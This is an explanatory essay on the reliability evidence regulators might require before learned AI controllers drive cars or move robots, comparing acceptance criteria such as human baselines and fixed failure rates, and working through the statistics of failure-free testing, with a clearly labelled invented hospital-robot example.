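# What evidence of reliability should regulators require before an AI model controls a machine?

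## What is handed over when an AI model controls a machine?

AI models can now drive taxis, move robot arms, fly drones and, in research settings, guide surgical instruments. Before such a machine enters service, a regulator often has to decide whether the model may move it without a person controlling each movement. Regulators have faced similar decisions about lifts, autopilots and factory robots, where they had to decide how much risk to tolerate and what would prove that the machine stays within that limit. AI models add a new difficulty because their behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that someone wrote down. A model trained this way is a learned controller when its outputs move a machine. Driverless cars have the longest public record of learned control, so most of the evidence comes from them. Robots that work among people in hospitals, shops and homes have no comparable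 record yet.

### The control loop

Every machine of this kind repeats a loop that engineers call sense, decide and act. Sensors measure the surroundings and the position of the machine's own parts, a controller computes the next movement, and motors carry it out. In a classical factory robot, an engineer programmed the deciding step, often as a fixed path inside a fenced area. A learned controller replaces that program.

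*M-WAM* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a model that controls a two-armed robot. The model receives camera images, the 3D coordinates of the points in view, outlines of the objects, the state of the robot's joints and an instruction in ordinary language. It returns a grid of numbers, with one row for each time step and one column for each part of the robot that the controller can move. The robot carries out this short sequence of movements, and the model then computes the next one from updated inputs. Each computation takes about 81 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. Approving the model means allowing it to set these numbers, which specify the robot's movements but don't identify the object in the gripper or a person standing nearby.

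Other software usually keeps some control over the machine. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety research, recommends a layered design in which the model proposes a movement and faster local controllers enforce limits on speed, force and workspace. These limits help, but they cannot stop every dangerous command, because whether a command is dangerous depends on the situation. Lowering an arm by ten centimetres is harmless over an empty tray but dangerous over a patient's hand. A correct command can also become dangerous if it arrives late. An unsafe command is therefore an output that, if nothing stopped it, would cause harm in the situation where the machine receives it.

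### Advising, acting under supervision, acting alone

How much control a regulator hands over depends on what happens when the human does nothing. If the model only advises, the machine stays as it was unless the user acts. If the model acts under supervision, the machine moves unless somebody stops it. If the model acts alone, nobody is in a position to stop the machine in time.

Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, started with its Recommended Cruise Level function, which uses a small neural network to suggest an efficient altitude that the pilot is free to ignore. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* reports that Collins and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose this low-criticality function so that they could work out what evidence to require for a neural network without exposing flights to much risk.

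Aviation and road transport each have a scale for how work is divided between people and automated systems. The scale from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), starts at Level 0, where AI analyses information with no link to decisions. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it decides or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. When EASA (2026) opened draft guidance for comment in June, it said that the human user in a Level 3 operation may be remote or absent. For cars, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes systems that only warn the driver, because a warning does not automate any driving. It classes Levels 1 and 2 as driver support and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving, in which the system performs the complete driving task while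 it is engaged.

The level numbers on the two scales do not correspond, and neither scale measures how well the machine performs. A Level 4 car can drive worse than an attentive human with a Level 2 car. A higher level means only that a person will have the chance to catch fewer of the machine's mistakes before they cause harm, so the case for safety must rest more on evidence about the machine itself.

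### Why ordinary certification fits badly

For conventional safety-critical software, engineers trace each written requirement to the code that implements it, test that code, and measure how much of the program the tests have exercised. Aviation's standards depend on this process, and Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, show where it fails for neural networks. A network learns its behaviour from examples, and people cannot interpret its numerical weights, so an auditor cannot trace a requirement to the weights that satisfy it. The usual measure of test coverage also fails, because almost any input exercises every neuron to some degree and a single test case can therefore score 100%.

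*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of writing a better specification to a gap between two levels of description. "Do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to turn into a formal rule, while pixels and raw sensor signals are precise but carry no meaning that a rule could use. An engineer can specify that a robot arm must stop when the force on it passes a limit, but nobody can list every pattern of pixels that shows a patient about to reach for the arm. This is much of the reason for training a model.

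Sources disagree about whether a model's outputs are repeatable. *WG-114*, which sets out the remit of an AI working group at EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues, by contrast, say that a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs. Repeatability depends on the design. M-WAM begins each computation from random noise and refines it in five steps, so the same scene can produce slightly different movements, whereas other networks always return the same output for the same input. A lack of repeatability is the smaller worry, because even a perfectly repeatable network can still do something harmful on an input that no tester tried.

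Such inputs are common, because the conditions in which a machine works always differ somewhat from those in its training data. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. For a hospital robot, it might be a new floor covering, a different uniform or a camera that a trolley has knocked. Conventional software can also fail when conditions change, but its designers can usually state the range of inputs they wrote it for. With a learned controller, testers have to discover the range it can handle.

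Each update to a model reopens the question of what is handed over. Aircraft software stays frozen after certification, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out, while developers keep retraining AI systems, refreshing their data and connecting them to new tools. In conventional code, an engineer can often show that a change to one module does not affect another. A neural network uses the same weights for many behaviours, so teaching a robot to open a new kind of drawer may change how it hands over a cup. Updates can also make a model lose earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, 2025) partly addresses this by computing a region of possible weights in which every version of the model provably meets a given specification, and keeping each update inside that region. The guarantee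 covers only what the specification covers, and a specification is still missing for robots that work among people.

Freezing the model removes part of the difficulty. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes once in service, from "learning" AI, which adapts as it works, and intends to start with learned AI. The draft aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324, makes the same choice. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, treats a deployed model as ordinary software that either meets its requirements or does not, and judges it by measured performance. That is defensible for a fixed model with a narrow task. But the draft excludes the two most critical grades of aircraft function, and its publication date has slipped from June to the end of December 2026. Aviation, which perhaps has the strictest certification habits of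 any industry, has no agreed method for letting a learned model perform its most critical functions.

### Capable, reliable, robust, safe

Demonstrations of robots tend not to distinguish between capability, reliability, robustness and safety. Capability means the machine can do the task. Reliability means it does the task correctly and repeatedly, and robustness means it still does so when conditions change. Safety means it does not cause harm, whether or not it completes the task.

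In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure some of these differences for software agents, which act on computers and not on the physical world. To measure consistency, they run the same task many times and compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because the score reflects how predictable the outcome is, regardless of the agent's ability. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64. Across 15 models, they found that large recent gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, which they define broadly to include robustness.

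For robots, the clearest case is a controller that does well on a standard test but fails when conditions change. Wu and colleagues compared four controllers on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and all four succeeded about 98% of the time. They then ran the same controllers, without retraining, on *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which alters the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of instructions, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the layout of objects. Success rates ranged from 23% to 85%. LingBot-VA had the lowest, although it had scored highest of the four on the standard test. In a separate simulation, its success rate fell from 92% to 36% when the researchers raised the camera by five centimetres.

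M-WAM, the researchers' own model, lost less than seven points after the same camera move. But it uses 3D coordinates computed from the camera's position, which the researchers recalculated after the move. That correction would be missing if somebody bumped a camera in a hospital corridor. On a real robot, M-WAM completed 28 of 60 trials, twice as many as the best competing model.

A controller's robustness also depends on which conditions change. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a controller whose success rate fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points when testers changed the lighting, the background or the sensor noise. When they moved the camera, its success rate dropped to 9.8%. Testing only the first three changes would have made it look very robust.

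None of these figures measures safety. Most failed grasps hurt nobody, so a success rate of 36% does not mean that the other 64% of attempts were dangerous. Conversely, a robot can load the drawer as instructed but strike someone's arm on the way, and a test of task completion would record a success. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls this unsafe success and recommends that evaluators count it separately. A robot that refuses every task is useless but unlikely to hurt anyone, although one that is balancing or holding a heavy load may do harm by stopping abruptly.

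### What an approval settles

Whenever regulators approve a system, they decide how much risk is acceptable, under which operating conditions, what evidence to rely on, and who checks that evidence. They make these four decisions even if they don't write them all down.

The acceptance criterion is the stated level of risk or performance. Under the United Nations rules for automated driving, for instance, a vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News (2026). The operating conditions, which engineers call the "operational design domain", are the places, tasks, speeds, weather and people for which the machine is approved. Under a draft UN regulation summarised by the law firm Sidley, a car maker must describe the geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic.

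A robot with arms needs a longer description than "indoor operation". The description should state which gripper and tools the robot carries, how heavy its load is, what it may touch, how close people may come, and who is supervising, because these factors largely determine the danger. Tests with one gripper do not show that the robot is safe with another. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando (2026) argues that evaluators should examine the model together with its body, site, staff routines and safety equipment, since success on a benchmark does not show readiness for a hospital or a factory.

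Evidence may include trials, simulations, design analysis and records from earlier use, which a company can assemble into a structured argument known as a safety case. The company itself, an independent laboratory or the regulator may check it. A stricter limit on risk usually requires more testing. Narrower operating conditions leave less for the evidence to cover, so a regulator without enough evidence for the full job can approve a smaller one instead of refusing outright.

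The legal form determines when the checking happens. Under pre-market approval, an authority or a body it appoints must accept the evidence before the maker may sell the product. UN Regulation 185 on automated driving, adopted in June (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), works this way. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and sells it, and the authority can investigate or order a recall afterwards. A permit allows a named operator to use a machine in stated places and on stated terms, and the authority can withdraw it. An exemption releases a product from a rule it does not meet, usually for a limited number of units or a limited time and in return for other safeguards. One machine may need more than one of these. For example, a maker may certify a driverless car itself, but the taxi company still needs a permit to carry passengers.

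### An invented hospital robot

To make the quantities easier to compare, suppose one learned controller runs a fleet of hospital robots with arms. All the figures in this example are invented, including the limit on risk, which no regulator has set.

| Invented hospital robot | Figure |
|---|---|
| Robots in the fleet | 100 |
| Working hours per robot per year | 2,000 |
| Fleet total per year | 200,000 robot-hours |
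| Illustrative limit on serious failures | 1 per 1,000,000 robot-hours |
| Unsafe commands from the controller | 1 per 100 robot-hours |

A serious failure is an event in which the machine causes or contributes to death or serious injury. At the limit, this hypothetical fleet would have one such event every five years on average. The controller issues 2,000 unsafe commands a year across the fleet, or 20 per robot. A nurse working beside one robot might go more than two weeks without an unsafe command and come to think the robot is dependable.

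Over a million robot-hours, the hypothetical controller issues 10,000 unsafe commands, and the limit allows at most one of them to cause death or serious injury. Some would do only minor harm even if nothing stopped them, but nobody knows in advance how many. To meet the limit, the hospital needs a controller that issues far fewer unsafe commands, or something that reliably stops them before they reach a patient.

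## How safe must the machine be?

The limit in the invented hospital example, one serious failure per million robot-hours, was arbitrary. A real regulator has to choose an acceptance criterion and defend it to the people who will bear the risk. Many possible criteria compare the machine with a human doing the same job, but differ in which human they use. Others set a maximum rate of harm, require the operator to keep reducing risk until the next improvement costs too much, or forbid making any group of people worse off.

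These criteria can lead to opposite verdicts on the same machine. Suppose the invented hospital robot is about to take over deliveries from porters, and the hospital knows exactly how often the porters hurt somebody. The figures here are also invented. Porters as a whole cause 1.5 deaths or serious injuries per million working hours, while those who are trained, rested and attentive cause 0.6. The robot causes 0.9, a third of them in accidents nobody could have foreseen. Patients in wheelchairs account for 0.2 of the porters' 1.5 but 0.4 of the robot's 0.9, because its camera points over their heads. Slowing the arm near patients would cut the robot's rate to 0.7 at almost no cost.

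| Criterion | Verdict on the invented hospital robot |
|---|---|
| Safer than the average human | Pass: 0.9 against 1.5 |
| As safe as a careful and competent human | Fail: 0.9 against 0.6 |
| No at-fault accidents, read strictly | Fail: 0.6 were avoidable |
| Fixed rate of 1 per million hours | Pass: 0.9 against 1 |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Fail until the hospital slows the arm |
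| No group worse off | Fail: risk to wheelchair users doubles |

The robot would seriously hurt 40% fewer people than the porters do, and most of the criteria would still reject it.

### Which human?

In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), Britain's law-reform bodies, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, set out the main human comparisons for driverless cars. They asked whether a car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an at-fault accident, or safer overall than the average driver. No option won a majority of the 89 responses. Twenty-four respondents chose the average-driver standard, 22 the careful-driver standard and 5 the standard of a driver without at-fault accidents, while the other 38 proposed variations or something different.

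The average is a much lower standard than it sounds, because it includes drunk, drowsy and disqualified drivers. Its supporters thought it realistic. Mobileye, which develops self-driving systems, estimated that human drivers have one accident per 50,000 hours of driving, a figure it described as a back-of-the-envelope calculation from American statistics. A joint paper by carmakers and their suppliers, published by BMW Group, adopted a similar test called "positive risk balance", which requires the machine to do less harm overall than average human driving, though perhaps only slightly less. Respondents who wanted a bigger margin suggested up to 75%. Bryan Reimer of MIT proposed starting at 5 to 10% and raising the requirement every other year.

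The Commissions pointed out that a car that only had to match the average human driver could sometimes crash the way a drunk driver does, and the regulator would have to accept that crash as part of the scheme. Society does not accept such crashes from drunk drivers. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving.

Few respondents wanted the at-fault test, although its supporters thought it easier to quantify than carefulness. The Commissions ranked it as less demanding than careful driving, but taken literally it is more demanding, since even careful drivers sometimes cause accidents. A set of European Commission safety requirements comes close to the literal version by requiring that an automated vehicle not cause any foreseeable and preventable accident. The test's weakness is that it doesn't count injuries in accidents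 where the automated car isn't at fault. A car that brakes hard at every shadow may be blameless each time another driver runs into the back of it, even though people in both cars are hurt.

Besides the type of driver, the regulator must choose the vehicle, road and country to use in the comparison. Insurers told the Commissions that the fair comparison was with a human in a modern car with the best driver assistance. Others said that a driverless bus should be compared with other buses, which are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole. Road deaths in some American states and EU countries are more than four times as high as in Britain, so a car that was only as safe as drivers there could make British roads more dangerous.

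The Commissions concluded that automated driving should at least cause fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers in Britain. They left ministers to decide how much safer it had to be, since that was a political question, but said the standard must be measurable.

### What Britain chose

Parliament partly settled the matter in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government's safety principles to aim for driverless cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. In June the Department for Transport published draft principles in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), and set the standard at the minimum the Act allows, equivalence with a careful and competent driver.

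The department argued that this standard already exceeds the average, and that nobody, including industry, had defined a higher one that a regulator could measure. It also wanted to match the UN rules and feared that extra British requirements would delay the cars and any safety benefits. ITS UK, a transport technology association, called the draft "a strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Other respondents to an earlier call for evidence had found the standard unambitious for a machine that never gets tired or drunk.

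When the department asked people what "careful and competent" meant, they talked about how such a driver behaves and seldom about how many accidents the driver has. The draft's criteria are therefore whether a car controls itself smoothly, anticipates hazards, obeys traffic law, deals safely with other road users and adapts to the road and weather. Examiners already judge human drivers in much the same way. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, in which the reference is a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

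*Automated vehicles* then argues, with too little support, that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers and road safety will improve. Good conduct in the tested situations is necessary, but it is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, because driving examiners already know a great deal about what else a person can do. They can trust someone who handles a busy junction well to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat, whereas a learned controller might handle the junction equally well and miss the pedestrian.

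Some respondents had asked for a numerical target instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to the safest few per cent of them. The department gave several reasons for refusing:

- British trials are too small and too local to show, in the short to medium term, whether a car meets such a target.
- Accident rates vary with the type of road, and local records are patchy. Some police forces have had trouble collecting the data, which hardly affects national trends but makes local comparisons unreliable.
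- Collision statistics arrive after the cars are on the road, whereas the minister must decide before.

Small trials and late results are good reasons not to make a number the test for authorisation, but they don't justify doing without one once the cars are in service and data accumulate. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had expected the standard to guide judgement before deployment and become measurable later, so that a regulator could suspend cars that consistently missed it. The government will still have to report every year on whether the fleet meets the Act's two aims. But the draft contains no figure at which the fleet would fail, so a minister can explain away almost any result.

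### A comparison each manufacturer can define

The UN regulation on automated driving also uses a competent human as its yardstick, but it is not yet fully adopted. Countries voted on it in June, and the United Nations (2026) received the text in late July and started a six-month objection period. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the talks on vehicle rules, has accompanying guidance. Its *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the human comparison as a general concept. Manufacturers should explain how they define and apply it, and they may combine several methods, none of which counts as better than another. Britain proposed similar wording in May (UNECE, 2026), less than three weeks before it published its own behaviour-based draft. The guidance may come to a vote in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on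 Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The guidance allows two broad approaches. A manufacturer using a reference driver might model an attentive person's reaction time and braking, then check whether the car avoids every collision that person would avoid. A manufacturer using a behavioural approach might have assessors grade the car's conduct. Manufacturers could also use accident data from real drivers, provided they select and process it appropriately.

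This freedom makes sense while nobody knows which method works best, and companies would be tempted to train for a single prescribed test. But it means that two approved cars may have met different standards. For example, a car that passes against a reference driver who reacts in a second and a half might fail against one who reacts in three-quarters of a second. An approval authority can still examine each argument on its merits, but neither the authority nor the public can rank the results. The regulation as a whole depends more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, as its Japanese co-chair explained in March, according to minutes attached to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

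As a modest remedy, regulators could require every manufacturer to publish its reference driver's main parameters and to report results against both that driver and one shared by all manufacturers.

### Numbers that count different things

A fixed rate seems to avoid these arguments. The best-known one for driverless vehicles appears in a footnote to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours. The figure is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. It is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle adds no unreasonable risk compared with similar manually driven transport. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the rules this March but did not change the footnote.

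Because the criterion counts deaths per hour, the death rate it allows per kilometre depends on speed. At an average of 40 km/h, one death per 10 million hours means one per 400 million kilometres. At 20 km/h it means one per 200 million, so a slow city shuttle could kill twice as many people per kilometre and still meet the criterion. The footnote also leaves open whether a death counts when another driver caused the crash.

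Guidance for large airliners calls for each catastrophic failure condition, typically one that destroys the aircraft, to occur less than once per billion flight hours. That limit is a hundred times lower than the EU's figure for road vehicles, but it applies to each condition separately. Its drafters started from about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of those to aircraft systems, and divided the result among an assumed hundred possible catastrophic conditions. Their target for all systems together was therefore one serious accident per 10 million flight hours, the same number as the EU's figure, though an airliner accident may kill hundreds of people.

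In factories and process plants, the standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions, such as an emergency stop, into four bands called safety integrity levels. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the bands range from one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at the lenient end to one per billion hours at the strict end. A dangerous failure means that the safety function would not work if needed, even if nobody is hurt because the need never arises.

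| Figure | What it counts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU road vehicles: 1 per 10 million hours | Deaths | The vehicle's operation as a whole |
| Airliners: 1 per billion flight hours | Catastrophic failure conditions | Each condition separately |
| IEC 61508: 1 per 100,000 to 1 per billion hours | Dangerous failures, whether or not anyone is hurt | One safety function |
| Invented hospital robot: 1 per million hours | Deaths and serious injuries | The whole robot |

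Ranking these rates by strictness would therefore be a mistake. The invented robot's limit is ten times the EU's, but the two would allow the same number of deaths per hour if one in ten of the robot's serious failures were fatal.

The aviation and factory figures are also of limited use for learned controllers, because engineers calculate them mainly from random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks or a circuit that burns out. Neither industry assigns a failure rate to mistakes in software design. Both instead require a disciplined development process, which becomes more demanding as the possible consequences get worse. A learned controller's mistakes come from its training rather than from worn-out parts, so applying "one in a billion" to it would mean using a figure that aircraft makers have never had to demonstrate for their software.

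### Reducing risk further, and sharing it fairly

A company that has met a fixed rate has no reason to go further, even if the next improvement is cheap. British workplace law avoids this by requiring employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a collapse in a coal mine, the courts have read this to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Under this rule, the invented hospital would have to slow its robot's arm near patients, regardless of the porters' record.

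The rule adapts as technology improves, and it requires no human baseline. But on its own, it can allow a very dangerous machine if no affordable precaution exists, so regulators also need to set a maximum acceptable risk. The rule also rewards companies for concluding that precautions are too expensive, so regulators must know enough about the alternatives to challenge a claim that a better sensor would cost too much.

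Any criterion based only on total harm can conceal a transfer of risk from one group to another. Transport for London told the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured in the city in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants. A driverless car could reduce the total by protecting its passengers while increasing the danger to cyclists. The Commissions wanted the standard to ensure that no existing group faced a greater risk than before. The draft principles in *Automated vehicles* are weaker, as they rule out only a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group.

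There are practical reasons for the softer wording. If people are divided into enough groups, some group will come out worse by chance alone. Small groups also have few accidents, which makes a real increase hard to detect. A workable rule would name in advance the groups with a specific reason to be at risk, such as people whom the sensors detect poorly or who cannot get out of the way.

### Does waiting cost lives?

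If driverless cars will eventually be much safer than human drivers, a strict safety criterion also leads to deaths, because it delays their use. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled the effects of admitting cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver and of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Admitting them early saved more lives in nearly all the futures they simulated, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of American lives. Slotkin makes a similar case in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), and blames the delay partly on people's belief that they drive better than average.

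The first self-driving cars provide little of the benefit. If 100 people a year die on some set of journeys, and cars that are 10% safer take over a tenth of the driving, they save one life a year. They save many more later, as they spread and improve, so the argument for early deployment depends heavily on the assumption that it makes the cars improve faster. If developers could learn nearly as much from supervised trials, waiting would cause far fewer deaths.

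The argument also assumes that the regulator knows the cars are 10% safer. Nobody can establish such a small difference in deaths before launch. A regulator that admits cars that seem slightly safer than human drivers will sometimes admit cars that are less safe. One reason to require a larger margin is to guard against that error.

Other critics accept the arithmetic but still object. One objection is that pedestrians, unlike passengers, have not consented to the risk of a driverless car. Human drivers also impose risks on pedestrians without asking, so this objection is strongest where the people who benefit are not the people in danger. Another is that driverless cars may cause new kinds of harm. A car might avoid ten crashes that a drowsy human would have caused, then kill someone whom any sober driver would have seen. That person would have lived with human drivers on the road, even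 though there would have been more crashes overall. Because every car in a fleet runs the same model, the same mistake can recur across a city until the company corrects it.

The worry about trust is different because it is itself a prediction about lives. Direct Line Group, an insurer, warned the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that more accidents at the start could put people off the technology for a long time. If so, a permissive policy could delay the benefits it was meant to bring forward. A survey cited in *Automated vehicles* provides some evidence for this view. It found that raising safety above the careful and competent level could significantly increase public support. The survey does not show how people would react to an actual death.

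The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nobody who responded to the Commissions argued that economic or social benefits would justify more road injuries. The case for deploying machines early is strong where human error already kills many people and the authority can quickly withdraw a bad machine. Driving meets at least the first condition.

### When there is no human record

Most jobs that robots might take over in hospitals, shops and homes fail this test. A hospital may log its accidents, but it rarely knows how many hours its staff spent on each task, so a regulator could not get real values for the porters' figures used above. The argument for early deployment also does not hold where people doing the job hurt almost nobody. Delaying a delivery robot means the hospital goes without the saved labour and the convenience, but it leads to deaths only if the shortage of staff is harming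 patients.

A regulator could still borrow the behavioural half of the British approach. Experienced nurses could describe how a careful colleague hands a drink to a confused patient, and then grade the robot. But driving has a highway code, a licensing test and professional examiners, and most of these tasks have nothing comparable. Nurses would also be unlikely to list mistakes that no nurse makes, such as failing to recognise a hand under a blanket. It might be better to compare the robot with the existing alternative, such as a conventional delivery cart that follows a fixed route and has no arm. If the cart does the job with less risk, the learned controller needs to offer some benefit that justifies the extra risk.

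Of the criteria that do not depend on a human record, the most suitable is probably a ceiling on the risk to the most exposed person, combined with a duty to reduce risk below that ceiling as far as reasonably practicable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long used such a scheme. It treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that a worker should bear, and 1 in 10,000 as the most for a member of the public. It regards the risk as broadly acceptable only at around 1 in a million.

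Applying the scheme to the invented hospital robot shows that the hourly limit can be too lax for a long-stay patient. Suppose a nurse spends all of one robot's 2,000 working hours a year beside it and is the person hurt whenever it fails. At one serious failure per million hours, her chance of death or serious injury is 1 in 500 a year. If one in ten of those failures is fatal, also an invented figure, her chance of being killed is 1 in 5,000 a year. That is below the ceiling for workers but far above the broadly acceptable level, so the hospital would have to keep looking for improvements. A long-stay patient with the same exposure would face twice the ceiling for the public. Before using the robot on that patient's ward, the hospital would have to halve the permitted failure rate or keep the robot away from the bed for at least half its working hours.

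## How long must it run without serious harm to prove it?

The most direct evidence that a machine stays within a regulator's limit is a long period of operation in which it seriously hurts nobody. The period needed depends on the limit and on how sure the regulator wants to be, and for serious failures it is usually years.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose serious failures occur independently at a constant average rate of r per hour, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance that a machine runs for T hours without a serious failure is then e^(−rT), so a longer test makes it less likely that an unreliable machine passes by luck. If r is the highest failure rate regulators allow, a machine at that limit has a 5% chance of passing when e^(−rT) = 0.05, which gives T = ln(20)/r, or about 3.0/r hours. A machine that fails more often has an even smaller chance of passing.

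The invented hospital robot has a limit of one serious failure per million hours, so it must run for 3 million robot-hours without one. Its fleet of 100 robots together works 200,000 hours a year and would take 15 years. If the test plan allows one serious failure, the probability of having none or one, e^(−rT)(1 + rT), must fall to 5%, which takes about 4.74 million hours, or 24 years. Allowing two failures takes more than 31 years.

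For any record without failures, the same rule gives a confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results. After T hours without a failure, the bound is 3.0/T. A first year without a serious failure shows only that the hypothetical fleet has fewer than 15 serious failures per million hours, a bound fifteen times the limit.

The 95% means that an unacceptable robot would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that a robot that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. Good robots often fail the test too. A robot whose true rate of serious failures is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without one, and even a robot ten times better than required fails the test about a quarter of the time.

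Accepting less confidence shortens the test. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards from a car's design limitations rather than broken parts, applies the same formula to automatic emergency braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard uses 67% confidence in its example and sets no minimum. At 67% confidence, the hospital robot would need 1.1 million hours, or five and a half years, but an unacceptable robot could pass one time in three.

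A bigger fleet also shortens the test. With 1,500 robots, the hospital would need one year instead of 15. But putting 1,500 unproven robots to work among patients is almost the same as deploying them, and if their true rate of serious harm is right at the limit, they will seriously hurt about three people during the test.

### The RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, is the classic application of this arithmetic to driverless cars. Its human benchmarks come from American statistics for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

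| Miles needed, from Kalra and Paddock | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show an improvement, if the car is really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

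Showing an improvement takes so much longer because the test has to distinguish between two similar death counts. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would kill about 124 people and a car that is 20% safer would kill about 99. Chance commonly moves such a count by ten or so in either direction, so a shorter test could not reliably tell the two apart. Kalra and Paddock also give 5 billion miles for the same comparison, but a car that really was 20% safer would pass a test of that length only half the time. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

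Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo's, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo has since driven far more, but mostly after it began carrying passengers. The RAND figures concern what a company can prove before launch, and they still hold for that purpose.

Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure in a few million miles, but inferring the death rate from them requires some reason to think that the ratio of deaths to minor crashes is the same for the machine as for human drivers. A cautious car that often gets hit from behind at low speed, but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at high speed, would have a different ratio. The human crash rate is also uncertain, because many crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock give 382 crashes per 100 million miles as a possible truer figure for human drivers, about twice the reported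 190.

### California's 50,000 miles

California requires a company to test a light vehicle for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy commercially, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For heavy vehicles, the minimum is 500,000 miles in each phase. The company must also prepare a safety case.

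Fifty thousand miles is very little statistical evidence. If the car has no crashes, the upper confidence bound on its crash rate is 60 per million miles. Human drivers have about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles in the RAND figures, so a crash-free record is compatible with a car that crashes more than 30 times as often. Allowing for unreported crashes reduces that multiple to about 16. A car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would have a 39% chance of finishing the phase without a crash. For deaths, the bound is more than 5,000 times the human rate. In the first phase, the record also partly reflects the safety driver, who will have prevented some crashes.

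The minimum is still useful because it catches gross faults. Any fault that occurs at least once every 17,000 miles on average has a 95% chance of appearing within 50,000. Such faults could include repeated misreading of one kind of junction, a sensor that overheats on hot afternoons, or a remote-assistance link that drops out in one part of town. The minimum also filters out companies that cannot keep a test programme running. But meeting it is not evidence that a car is as safe as a human driver. Any such evidence California has for a given car must come from the safety case.

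### Why testing cannot prove the most demanding targets

People who assessed aircraft and nuclear software faced the same difficulty decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours. They calculated that waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure would still be too few for a sound estimate.

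According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), an observer who starts with no idea how reliable a program is, and then watches it run for t hours without a failure, should give it only even odds of running another t hours without one. After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance that the next million will also be failure-free is about one in a thousand. The observer would need to see the program run for a billion hours without failing to have even odds of another billion.

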